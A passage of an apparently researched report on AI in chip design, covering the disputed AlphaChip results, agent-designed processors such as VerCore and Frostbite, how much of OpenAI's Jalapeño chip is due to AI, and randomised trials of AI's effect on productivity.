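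AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and places the macros one at a time, largest first. A conventional algorithm then arranges the logic gates in clusters, treating the wires between them as springs. Only then does AlphaChip receive its score:

score = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. All three measures are quick estimates, used because a commercial design tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement properly and AlphaChip needs tens of thousands of attempts to learn.

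Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained AlphaChip for 48 hours on 20 blocks from TPUs, Google's AI chips (pre-training). They then gave it up to six hours to lay out each of five blocks not used in pre-training. They compared the results with the layouts Google's engineers had made over several months for the previous TPU, and with layouts from RePlAce, a free academic program.

AlphaChip's layouts had better worst negative slack than the engineers' on all five blocks. They had smaller area on four, lower power and shorter wires on three, and better total negative slack on only two. One block was 16% smaller, but the other differences in area were below 1%. Mirhoseini and colleagues concluded that AlphaChip matched or outperformed the engineers on area, power and wire length, although its layouts used almost 2% more power on two of the blocks.

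The researchers judged three of RePlAce's five layouts unusable because signals arrived too late or the wiring was too crowded. However, they had run RePlAce on mostly default settings, without its option for improving timing. The comparison with the engineers was also slightly uneven, because the engineers supplied their own figures and may have used a different version of the evaluation software.

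The six hours also exclude pre-training. Using 16 machines for six hours takes 96 machine-hours per block, while pre-training took 20 machines 48 hours, or 960 machine-hours. Pre-training triples the computing per block when spread over five blocks, but would add little per block if spread over several hundred.

### The first attempt to reproduce it

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on designs that other researchers could obtain. Kahng, a prominent chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, presented the first results in March 2023. Communications of the ACM reported that the method had not performed as Google claimed.

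The San Diego researchers compared AlphaChip with several methods, including simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s. This method makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also accepts some that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre arrangement. In *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov combined the San Diego results with those of an unpublished study from inside Google. Markov concluded that AlphaChip was worse than simulated annealing, human designers and commercial software, and that the *Nature* paper had withheld most of the inputs needed to check its results.

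*Nature* began an investigation. In September 2023 it added a note to the paper saying the performance claims were in question, and the next day it withdrew a favourable commentary Kahng had written in 2021, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego group had not run the published method. The group had skipped pre-training, collected training data with 26 processes instead of 512, used half as many graphics processors, and stopped some runs early. Its test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres. In Google's own tests on Ariane, a public processor design, AlphaChip without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version reached in six. The objection about pre-training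 was sound, because a test without it leaves out the method's main claimed advantage.

Goldie and colleagues also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had not disclosed that he co-wrote the unpublished Google study. A Google committee refused to release that study in 2022 because it found that the experiments did not support the conclusions. The ACM, which published a later version of Markov's critique, has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures. The other participants had interests too. Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, and Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded a company based on the ideas behind AlphaChip.

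Goldie and colleagues say that *Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024 and that an editor told them little needed correcting. In September, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the tool's name and the release of a pre-trained version. Critics were still not satisfied, because the five blocks in the main comparison remained secret. Markov told the journalist Halper that it was "nonsensical" to compare AlphaChip with AlphaFold, whose results many academic groups had validated through an open competition.

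### The 2025 re-test

In a revision dated November 2025, Cheng and colleagues answered most of the objections. They started from Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, increased the number of data-collection processes to 256, allowed twice the recommended amount of training, and added 7-nanometre designs. They still used eight graphics processors because Google researchers had earlier said that eight were enough. On the only layout Google has made public, they achieved a better score than Google's published run, which is good evidence that they operated AlphaChip correctly.

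The researchers tested three processor designs in three manufacturing technologies, completed the wiring with a commercial tool, and measured the results. The table gives their figures for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in 45-nanometre technology.

| Method | Wire length (pre-trained AlphaChip = 100) | Power (milliwatts) | Lateness of slowest signal (picoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
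| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 100 | 4,569 | 230 | 21,507 |
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 144 | 4,822 | 205 | 19,068 |
| Simulated annealing | 87 | 4,512 | 230 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 81 | 4,485 | 191 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 70 | 4,429 | 144 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 78 | 4,470 | 97 | under 12 hours in all |

Pre-training shortened AlphaChip's wires by 31%, so Google was right that it mattered, but every other method still did better. The commercial placer's wires were 30% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its layout used only 3% less power.

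AlphaChip did better on Ariane, the smallest design. In 45-nanometre technology, its layout had 23% longer wires than the commercial placer's but used 2% less power and had about a quarter of the total negative slack. In the nine tests overall, pre-trained AlphaChip had better total negative slack than simulated annealing in six but longer wires in seven. Human experts generally beat AlphaChip in five of the six tests on the two larger designs.

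These results are strong evidence that AlphaChip is not reliably superhuman on unfamiliar designs, but weaker evidence about TPUs, because Google can pre-train AlphaChip on earlier TPU blocks that outsiders cannot obtain. Those blocks are probably more like the next TPU than they are like BlackParrot. Cheng and colleagues wanted to test the 2021 claim, so they left out a newer gate-placement program that Goldie and colleagues recommend because it gives better results. Their study therefore does not measure the best layout AlphaChip can produce today.

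### Disagreements about facts and about the comparison

Google's main evidence of practical value is that it uses the layouts. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in the v5p, 25 in the Trillium TPU and seven in Google's Axion processor. A company is unlikely to put poor layouts into such expensive chips just to support a research paper, so this is good evidence that the layouts work and that Google's engineers found them at least competitive. But the engineers could have used another tool instead, and nobody manufactured the same TPU with a different layout to measure the difference.

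Google also ran a blind test in May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked layouts without knowing which method had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. If two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 1 less than 0.1% of the time. This test was better designed than the published comparison, but software licences prevented Google from publishing the details, so outsiders cannot check how well Google configured the commercial tools.

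The dispute over whether AlphaChip beat commercial software on TPU blocks in 2020 is therefore factual, and Google's data could settle it. Another factual dispute is whether AlphaChip gets hidden help from a rough layout made by commercial software, which Google used when grouping the logic gates. Cheng and colleagues had found that AlphaChip did worse when they replaced the rough layout with one that piled every component into a corner. Goldie and colleagues called this test contrived. They skipped the step that uses the rough layout and found almost no change on one TPU block, with a wire length of 5,133 compared with 5,176.

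The two sides also disagree about how much a good score means. On Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's quick score had a correlation of 0.26 with final wire length and 0.05 with final power, where 1 is perfect agreement. Goldie and colleagues accept that the correlation is weak but consider this normal in machine learning. They also object that the test covered one old technology and only the better-scoring layouts. If the correlation is as weak on modern chips, improving the score will do little to reduce power use.

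The dispute over the commercial baseline, by contrast, is about which comparison is fair. Goldie and colleagues consider it unfair to test AlphaChip against secret software that was released years later and might have borrowed its ideas. Cheng and colleagues reply that Cadence has offered its placer since 2019. Whether AlphaChip was an advance in 2021 depends on how it compared with the tools available then, but an engineer choosing a tool now should compare it with current ones.

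Computing cost matters less than the table suggests. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give, the AlphaChip run on BlackParrot cost about $2,100 and the simulated annealing run about $36. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a tape-out would pay the difference for a better layout, so the extra computing is a serious objection only if AlphaChip's layout is no better.

Design time is harder to compare. Mirhoseini and colleagues contrasted AlphaChip's six hours with months of human work, but the experts in the San Diego study took less than 12 hours per design. The months at Google included many rounds of revision on a commercial product, so neither figure shows how much time AlphaChip would save a typical team.

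Reinforcement learning had not displaced other placement methods by 2026. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip learns inefficiently from its attempts. It also proposes learning a better score from expert layouts, because a layout's quality also depends on factors such as power delivery. Thomas Andersen, an executive at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning in the core algorithms of design software had not really worked out, though Synopsys sells rival methods.

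### AlphaEvolve's smaller circuit

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that another of its systems, AlphaEvolve, had simplified a circuit for a future TPU. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to code and automatic tests to select the best. It rewrote part of the RTL code for an arithmetic circuit used in matrix multiplication, removing unnecessary bits. TPU engineers confirmed that the new version was correct.

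The AlphaEvolve technical report added that the software that later translates RTL into logic gates independently found the same saving. The fair baseline is therefore the circuit this software would have produced from the old code. Against that baseline, the gain is probably close to zero, and measuring the finished TPU would be unlikely to reveal a difference. The change is still useful evidence that a language model can find a correct improvement in a circuit that experts had already optimised.

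### VerCore

AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve each worked on one step of the design process. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an AI agent that carried out the whole process for a small processor called VerCore. The agent, built by their start-up Verkor, turned a 219-word specification into a finished layout in 12 hours.

It wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and then wrote the RTL code and tests for each part. It ran programs on the simulated processor and compared every result with that of Spike, a standard simulator for the RISC-V family of processors. In one case it found a wrong value in a register and traced the error to an instruction that should have been discarded after a jump. Once the tests passed, it used timing reports from the layout software to make the design faster. It built complete versions with different ways of handling jumps and chose the better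 one.

VerCore reached 1.48 gigahertz, a little below the specified 1.6 gigahertz, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a common test for small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare it with the Intel Celeron SU2300, a laptop chip they date to 2011, which ran at 1.2 gigahertz. If the two score the same, the Celeron does about 23% more work per clock tick. The Celeron also used real 45-nanometre transistors, while VerCore's speed assumes 7-nanometre ones. However, the Celeron is much larger and more complex. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but does not show whether the agent designed VerCore well.

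A better baseline would be an existing open RISC-V processor of the same type, laid out with the same software. Small processors of this kind are common teaching examples, and Verkor's follow-up paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), acknowledges the objection that the language models may have seen open designs during training. Verkor could measure the time saved by giving experienced engineers the same specification and tools. The 18 to 36 months that Krishna and colleagues mention are for leading commercial chips, which are far more complicated.

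Nobody had manufactured VerCore when Tom's Hardware reported on it in *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. The layout used ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so Verkor would have to redo the layout to make the chip. VerCore also has no caches, the fast memories that keep a processor supplied with data. Verkor estimates that the agent would still need five to ten human experts to reach a production-ready chip.

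Verkor planned to demonstrate VerCore on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure, but that would test only the logic, not the speed or power use of the 7-nanometre layout. By May the company had moved on to harder designs. A newer version of its agent took about 80 hours to design an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it runs. This is a better test of original design because the agent was less likely to have seen a finished example.

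### Frostbite

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, announced a more ambitious processor, Frostbite, in November 2026. The company's AI agents designed the processor's instruction set, its circuits and the compiler that translates programs for it. People chose the programs it should run well and the criteria for success.

Frostbite represents a program as a graph in which pairs of connected nodes interact by simple rules. Pairs that do not overlap can run at the same time, so the processor can spread work over many small units, called tiles, without the usual hardware for coordinating shared memory. The full design has 16 tiles, but Architect Labs compared a group of four with a conventional processor core of similar size on 25 programs. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that Frostbite's performance per watt was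 on average 4.59 times that of the conventional core.

The average was 6.02 on the ten programs the agents used to tune the design and 3.83 on the other 15. The second figure is a better guide to how Frostbite would do on new programs, though some of the gap may be because the two sets differ in difficulty. Even among the other 15, the advantage depended heavily on the program, ranging from 1.15 times on a recursive calculation, which has little work that can be split up, to 23.12 times on an image-processing operation, according to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*.

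The baseline is weak because it is a single core that executes instructions in order, at most two at a time, whereas leading processors have many cores and reorder instructions to avoid waiting. Users who mainly process images can also buy graphics processors, which already do this work in parallel. Architect Labs plans to compare Frostbite with larger processors on SPEC and PARSEC, two standard collections of test programs. For legal reasons, it has not named the baseline core, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

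A design can also change a lot on the way to a layout. Frostbite's clock speed was 800 megahertz when software first translated the RTL into gates, but 500 megahertz in the final layout. IT之家's *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍* reports that power estimates from the agents' fast model of the chip were initially off by up to 250%. After corrections, the model's estimates came within 5% of those from the detailed circuit design. The detailed figures are also simulated, because Frostbite had not taped out by late November and Architect Labs had given no date for manufacturing it. Redwood, the company's earlier AI-designed accelerator, runs only on an FPGA, though the company is preparing to have it made.

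### Elements of a fair comparison

A fair test of a chip-design tool gives every method the same specification, manufacturing process and final layout software. It compares the tool with a current commercial tool and with experienced engineers, and the developers of each method can advise on its settings. Testers should choose the test designs before anyone tunes the tools, and keep those designs out of the training data where possible. They should also report all the computing and labour each method used, including pre-training.

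The number of designs matters too. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win on all five blocks in a five-block test about 6% of the time, so AlphaChip's 2021 wins on worst negative slack in all five blocks were only modest evidence. Twenty blocks, as in Google's blind test, would give a clearer answer. Many of these tools use randomness, so testers should run each one several times and report the typical result as well as the best.

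Testers should measure power, timing and area after the software has completed the wiring. MLSysBook's *Architectural Claims and Design Loops*, from a textbook on computer architecture, says quick estimates are inaccurate but essential for an AI agent's search. MLSysBook's *What the Architect Owns* warns against treating a quick estimate of average power as enough evidence to approve a design. Testers also need software licences that let them publish their results. Cheng and colleagues got Cadence's permission to publish their scripts.

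The final step is to manufacture the AI design and the best competing design on the same process and measure several chips of each. Few companies would pay for a second chip just to test a design tool, but putting two versions of a block on one test chip would cost much less. Measurements of a complete product, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, can show that it beats its rivals but not how much AI contributed.

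## How much of a result is due to AI: the case of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip for inference, which means running a trained language model. The chip is a useful case for studying how much of a result is due to AI because it has been manufactured, outsiders have watched it run, and OpenAI has published figures for the circuits that AI improved. But nobody built the same chip without AI for comparison.

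### The chip and its makers

A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. The first phase is mostly arithmetic. In the second, the chip must read a lot of stored data for every token, so its arithmetic circuits often sit idle while the data arrives. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, reports that OpenAI's engineers tried to reduce this waiting by dividing the memory into slices and pairing each group of processing cores with its own slice. A dedicated network carries the messages that cores exchange most often. The chip also uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-speed memory.

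OpenAI's team, which averaged fewer than 100 people according to Infobae, designed the processor, the memory system and the network. Broadcom handled much of the physical design and helped with manufacturing. It also contributed its knowledge of connectivity, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Celestica worked on the boards and racks, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chips on a 3-nanometre process.

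### Where the engineers used AI

The team began using a language model, o3-mini, in early 2025, according to OpenAI's November 2026 account. Engineers wrote parts of the design with XLS, an open-source tool that lets them describe a circuit in something close to ordinary program code and then converts it into RTL. This suited language models, which are good at writing code. An engineer could ask a model to analyse or rewrite a circuit and then check the result.

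Much of this work was on arithmetic circuits. A calculation that takes longer than one clock cycle is divided into stages, with registers storing the intermediate values. The models tried different logic for each calculation and different ways of dividing it into stages, and looked for hardware that several operations could share. One redesigned multiplier needed about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

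OpenAI also credits AI with shortening the cycle in which engineers change a circuit, measure it and verify that it still works. ServeTheHome reports that the team made major changes right up to the RTL freeze, the day engineers stop changing the code so they can complete the layout.

The models were much less useful for layout and wiring, which Broadcom largely did with its own methods. The team used standard commercial software for the final checks before tape-out. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that there was no real alternative.

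The first chips came back from the factory in May 2026, and AI then helped write their software. In one test, an AI system raised the speed of an attention kernel (code for the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones) from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. That is a 287-fold gain, but the starting point was probably working code that nobody had yet tried to speed up. The 1.5- to 1.8-fold speedup over human experts' kernels, on selected parts of one model, is a better guide to AI's contribution.

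### Measured performance

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, both from the Blackwell generation. OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

| Language model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño | Same, Nvidia | Ratio | Shortest time per request, Jalapeño (seconds) | Same, Nvidia (seconds) |
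|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 1.65 | 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 5.31 |

OpenAI divided each chip's output by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by rated power gives the output per chip, which for Jalapeño is 11% higher than the GB200's on GPT-OSS, but lower than the GB300's by 17% on DeepSeek R1 and 23% on Kimi K2.5. Jalapeño's peak advantage is therefore mainly in power efficiency, which matters most to a company that is short of electricity. Shan and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI is short of it.

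The 1.7 figure for DeepSeek R1 somewhat overstates the practical advantage, because Nvidia's systems can use multi-token prediction, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the GB300 used this method and Jalapeño did not, Jalapeño's advantage fell to a factor of 1.5, according to ServeTheHome.

Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs at OpenAI's laboratory. They confirmed that models running on Jalapeño solved a set of school mathematics problems about as accurately as they did on Nvidia chips, which is evidence that the chip did not gain speed by making more errors. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and Shan and colleagues did not run the full set of benchmarks. They had no results from AgentX, a harder test that uses long, many-step conversations and more closely resembles the work of AI agents.

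Shan and colleagues also consider the comparison with Blackwell somewhat unfair. Nvidia's newer Rubin chip uses HBM4, as Jalapeño does, and was already reaching customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples. They therefore compared Jalapeño with the best public results for Rubin, from July. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt and about the same output per dollar. Only Rubin's results included multi-token prediction, so Jalapeño may have more room to improve, although the software for both chips was still immature.

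Shan and colleagues also report that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200. This can be consistent with Jalapeño beating Rubin while leading the GB200 by only 1.9 times, because the two ratios use different GB200 results. The Rubin ratio uses results from 2025, when the GB200's software was about as new as Rubin's is now, while OpenAI used the best results available in July 2026.

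### Whether anyone is using it

By early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that Jalapeño was serving customers. OpenAI said in August it planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. Shan and colleagues expect most of the production late in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* gave a similar outlook in November.

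On 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report that OpenAI was still in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre. Reuters could not verify the report. Shan and colleagues put the power needed for 128 chips and their host computers at roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips.

Jalapeño has therefore passed a working test and a partly independent comparison, but it has not reached repeatable production or confirmed real use.

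### Nine months, 16 months or 20 months

Published accounts give several durations for the project, mostly because they count from different events.

| Duration | Counted from | Counted to |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months | First RTL code, about February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 |
| About 16 months | Hiring of the first team members, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 |
| Under 20 months | Initial architecture, late 2024 | First chips, May 2026 |

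Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, and OpenAI's conference timeline also puts it in late 2025. Counting back nine months puts the first RTL in February 2025, which fits OpenAI's statement that it began using o3-mini early that year. Shan and colleagues also mention a different nine-month period, from tape-out to the benchmark results of August 2026.

Tom's Hardware quotes Ho as saying that work with the AI models started "back in November 2025". That date cannot be right, because tape-out nine months later would fall in August 2026, and engineering samples were already running in June. Ho may have meant November 2024, which would fit the date of the initial architecture.

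According to ServeTheHome's live notes, OpenAI's Codex was running on the chip in early 2026, but the other accounts date the first chips' return from the factory later. A May return is more likely because Infobae and Ho both give that date, Shan and colleagues counted three months of work on physical chips by August, and it allows the usual six months for manufacturing.

### Comparing the project with one that had no AI

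Attribution is the difference between a result and what the same project would have achieved without AI:

AI's contribution = result with AI − result of the same project without AI

The second term has to be based on what the team would have done instead. OpenAI might have hired more engineers, accepted a later date or used a conventional optimisation program. Synopsys and Cadence sold AI-assisted design tools before language models became useful for this work, so a project without any AI would be an unrealistic baseline. A sensible comparison removes the language models but keeps the team's budget and ordinary tools.

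OpenAI has published estimates of how much AI reduced the area of the chip's arithmetic circuits. In August it told SemiAnalysis that the reduction was 8% for the vector units and 10% for the matrix units. Matrix units do the large multiplications that dominate a language model's arithmetic, and vector units do most of the rest. In November OpenAI raised the vector figure to about 13% and left the matrix figure at 10%. The November figures are the team's estimates of standard-cell area, the space occupied by logic gates. The August figures may be based on a different measure, but OpenAI has not explained the change.

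OpenAI adds that tests on the manufactured chips proved these optimisations. Such tests can show that the smaller circuits work, but not that human engineers would have left them larger. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog post about an interview with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, reports that engineers had already optimised the components before the models improved them. This makes the baseline stronger, but the engineers might have found some of the same savings with the extra weeks.

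Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the savings apply to individual blocks rather than the whole chip. If matrix units are 10% smaller, about 11% more of them fit in the same space. Even if the chip's output also rose by 11%, that would explain only a small part of a lead of 50% to 90%. The real effect is probably smaller, because memory often limits how fast a chip generates tokens.

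*OpenAI Jalapeño: The Architectural Decisions Behind Its Inference Efficiency* (TechInsights, 2026) emphasizes the chip's architecture instead, especially how it keeps data close to the cores that need it. HBM4 memory and the 3-nanometre process probably helped too. OpenAI has not said that AI chose the architecture, and any company could buy the same memory.

AI may have contributed more to the measured results through the kernels. Suppose they gave a 1.8-fold speedup on parts of GPT-OSS that had taken 40% of the running time. The whole model would then run about 22% faster, and without the kernels Jalapeño's lead over the GB200 would shrink from 1.9 times to about 1.6. If those parts had taken 80% of the time, the lead would shrink to about 1.2. These shares are only illustrations, and human experts would have improved their kernels eventually, but the calculation suggests that much of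 AI's effect on the benchmark could come from software written after the chip existed.

The effect on the schedule is harder to estimate. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* compares Jalapeño's nine months with the usual two to three years from concept to tape-out, but the nine months exclude work on the concept. Ho says the old norm was 18 months to two years, without specifying when that period begins. Jalapeño was nine to 15 months faster than that norm if the period begins with the first RTL, or two to eight months faster if it begins with the hiring of a team.

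Both ranges reflect other factors as well as AI. Ho also credits a very talented team and some "pragmatic trade-offs", such as avoiding chips stacked in three dimensions. Brockman says the models' search for better circuits saved weeks. AI also sped up other parts of the work, so in total it could plausibly have shortened the schedule by anywhere from a few weeks to several months.

Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. It is some evidence, because a first-time team would be less likely to finish so quickly without such help. But a large budget, an experienced partner and a cautious design would also make a short schedule more likely. OpenAI sells the models it credits, so it benefits if chip companies believe AI shortened the schedule.

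Jalapeño's B0 stepping, a later version of the chip, delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the A0 version that OpenAI benchmarked. Tom's Hardware suggests that a gain this large may mean A0 had design oversights, and that outsiders cannot tell whether AI or people caused them.

### Dividing the credit between AI and Broadcom

Two contributors can each be essential to the same result. Suppose a chip is worth $100 million to OpenAI if it is ready by a deadline and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that Broadcom can finish the physical design in time only if AI has shortened the earlier work, and that the earlier work is useless without a physical design.

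| The project has | Value of the result |
|---|---|
| Neither AI nor Broadcom | $0 |
| AI only | $0 |
| Broadcom only | $0 |
| Both | $100 million |

The project would lose $100 million without AI and the same amount without Broadcom, so each company could truthfully say that the chip would have failed without its contribution. The two losses add up to $200 million, twice what the chip is worth, so they cannot be shares of the credit.

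The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the total without counting anything twice. It imagines the contributors joining the project one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. With two contributors there are only two orders, so the formula for AI is:

AI's share = ½ × (value with AI only − value with neither) + ½ × (value with both − value with Broadcom only)

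In this example, AI adds nothing if it joins first and $100 million if it joins second, so its share is the average of the two, $50 million. Broadcom's share is also $50 million, and together the shares equal the chip's value of $100 million.

More realistically, the project could have gone ahead without AI. Suppose Broadcom and the engineers would have produced a later and slightly larger chip worth $80 million, while AI without Broadcom would still have produced nothing. AI's share is now half of $0 plus half of $20 million, or $10 million. Broadcom's is half of $80 million plus half of $100 million, or $90 million.

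AI's contribution by the earlier definition is $20 million, because that is how much the project would lose without it. A company deciding whether to pay for AI should use this figure. The Shapley value suits problems such as dividing a bonus between partners who have to agree on shares of a fixed total.

Shapley shares also depend on which contributors are counted. If the first example also counts TSMC as a third essential contributor, each share falls from $50 million to $33.3 million, although AI did the same work. A statement that AI deserves 30% of the credit for a chip is therefore hard to interpret without the full list of contributors. Comparing the result with that of the same project without AI avoids this problem, but both methods require estimating the outcome of a project that nobody carried out.

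### Records that would settle the question

OpenAI probably already has much of the evidence needed to measure AI's contribution. A dated log of changes to the RTL would show which ones a model proposed, which ones engineers accepted, and how much area each saved. It should also include rejected proposals and the hours engineers spent checking them, since time spent on bad suggestions reduces the benefit. The log would also identify the models used. OpenAI names o3-mini as the first, while Infobae mentions o3 and Hardwareluxx mentions GPT-4o.

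An ablation, in which researchers remove one component and measure the result again, would provide stronger evidence. OpenAI could put the engineers' last versions of the arithmetic circuits back into the design, repeat the layout, and compare area, power and timing under the same conditions. It could also run a whole language model on Jalapeño with the experts' kernels and then with the AI's, which would need no new hardware. For either test to be fair, the engineers should get as much extra time to improve their versions as the AI project spent improving the AI's versions.

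Neither ablation would measure AI's effect on the schedule. A second team of similar skill would have to design a chip to the same specification without language models, which would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to run a randomised trial on a future chip, with engineers using AI to design only a random selection of its blocks. Comparing Jalapeño with its successor, which is approaching tape-out, would be less informative, because the team now has more experience and a design to build on.

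OpenAI's work with the chip company AMD is closer to a comparison with and without AI, because OpenAI's models started from circuits that AMD had already heavily optimised. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on parts of a future graphics processor, which it describes as about a year of progress in less than five months. If AMD's engineers would have needed a year to achieve 14%, they would have achieved about 5.6% in five months at a steady rate. AI would then account for about 8%.

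"Up to 14%" describes only the best result. OpenAI has not published an average or explained how it combined the three measures into one percentage. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture. AMD could measure the gain directly by putting the old and new versions of one circuit on the same test chip.

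## Measuring what AI adds to research and engineering teams

Researchers can measure what AI added to a circuit by putting the old and new versions on one test chip. To learn whether AI makes chip or materials teams more productive in general, they need to study many projects and a comparable group that worked without AI, because projects also differ in talent, budget and difficulty. Study designs differ mainly in how they obtain that group.

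### Randomised access

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the AI tool to people, teams or tasks at random. With enough of them, the groups with and without the tool will be similar in talent, task difficulty and other factors, including ones nobody recorded. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, access to AI is the likely cause.

One such trial, in software, also recorded what the users believed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. An engineer's recollection that AI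 saved weeks on a chip is the same kind of evidence as these developers' estimates.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Forty-seven new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

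Laboratories and chip companies could have the same trouble finding people willing to work without AI. Engineers working without AI will also hear what it suggested to colleagues in the same laboratory, and this spillover makes the groups more alike. Few companies have enough similar projects to randomise, and a tool may be obsolete before the first project ends.

A trial also has to use an outcome measure that includes any delays AI causes later in a project. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted while review time and bugs grew several times faster. A materials team could use AI to propose candidates faster than its laboratory can test them. Time to a working sample or a chip tape-out would include such delays, which time spent at a desk would miss.

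### Novices at the laboratory bench

Researchers have run a few randomised trials in physical laboratories, mainly to find out whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology. For the largest, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

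Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no benefit on its main measure. AI users did better at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though chance could explain the difference. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with a small harm or a large benefit.

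The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks were too hard. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants' beliefs about AI also didn't match the results in this study. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI began to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

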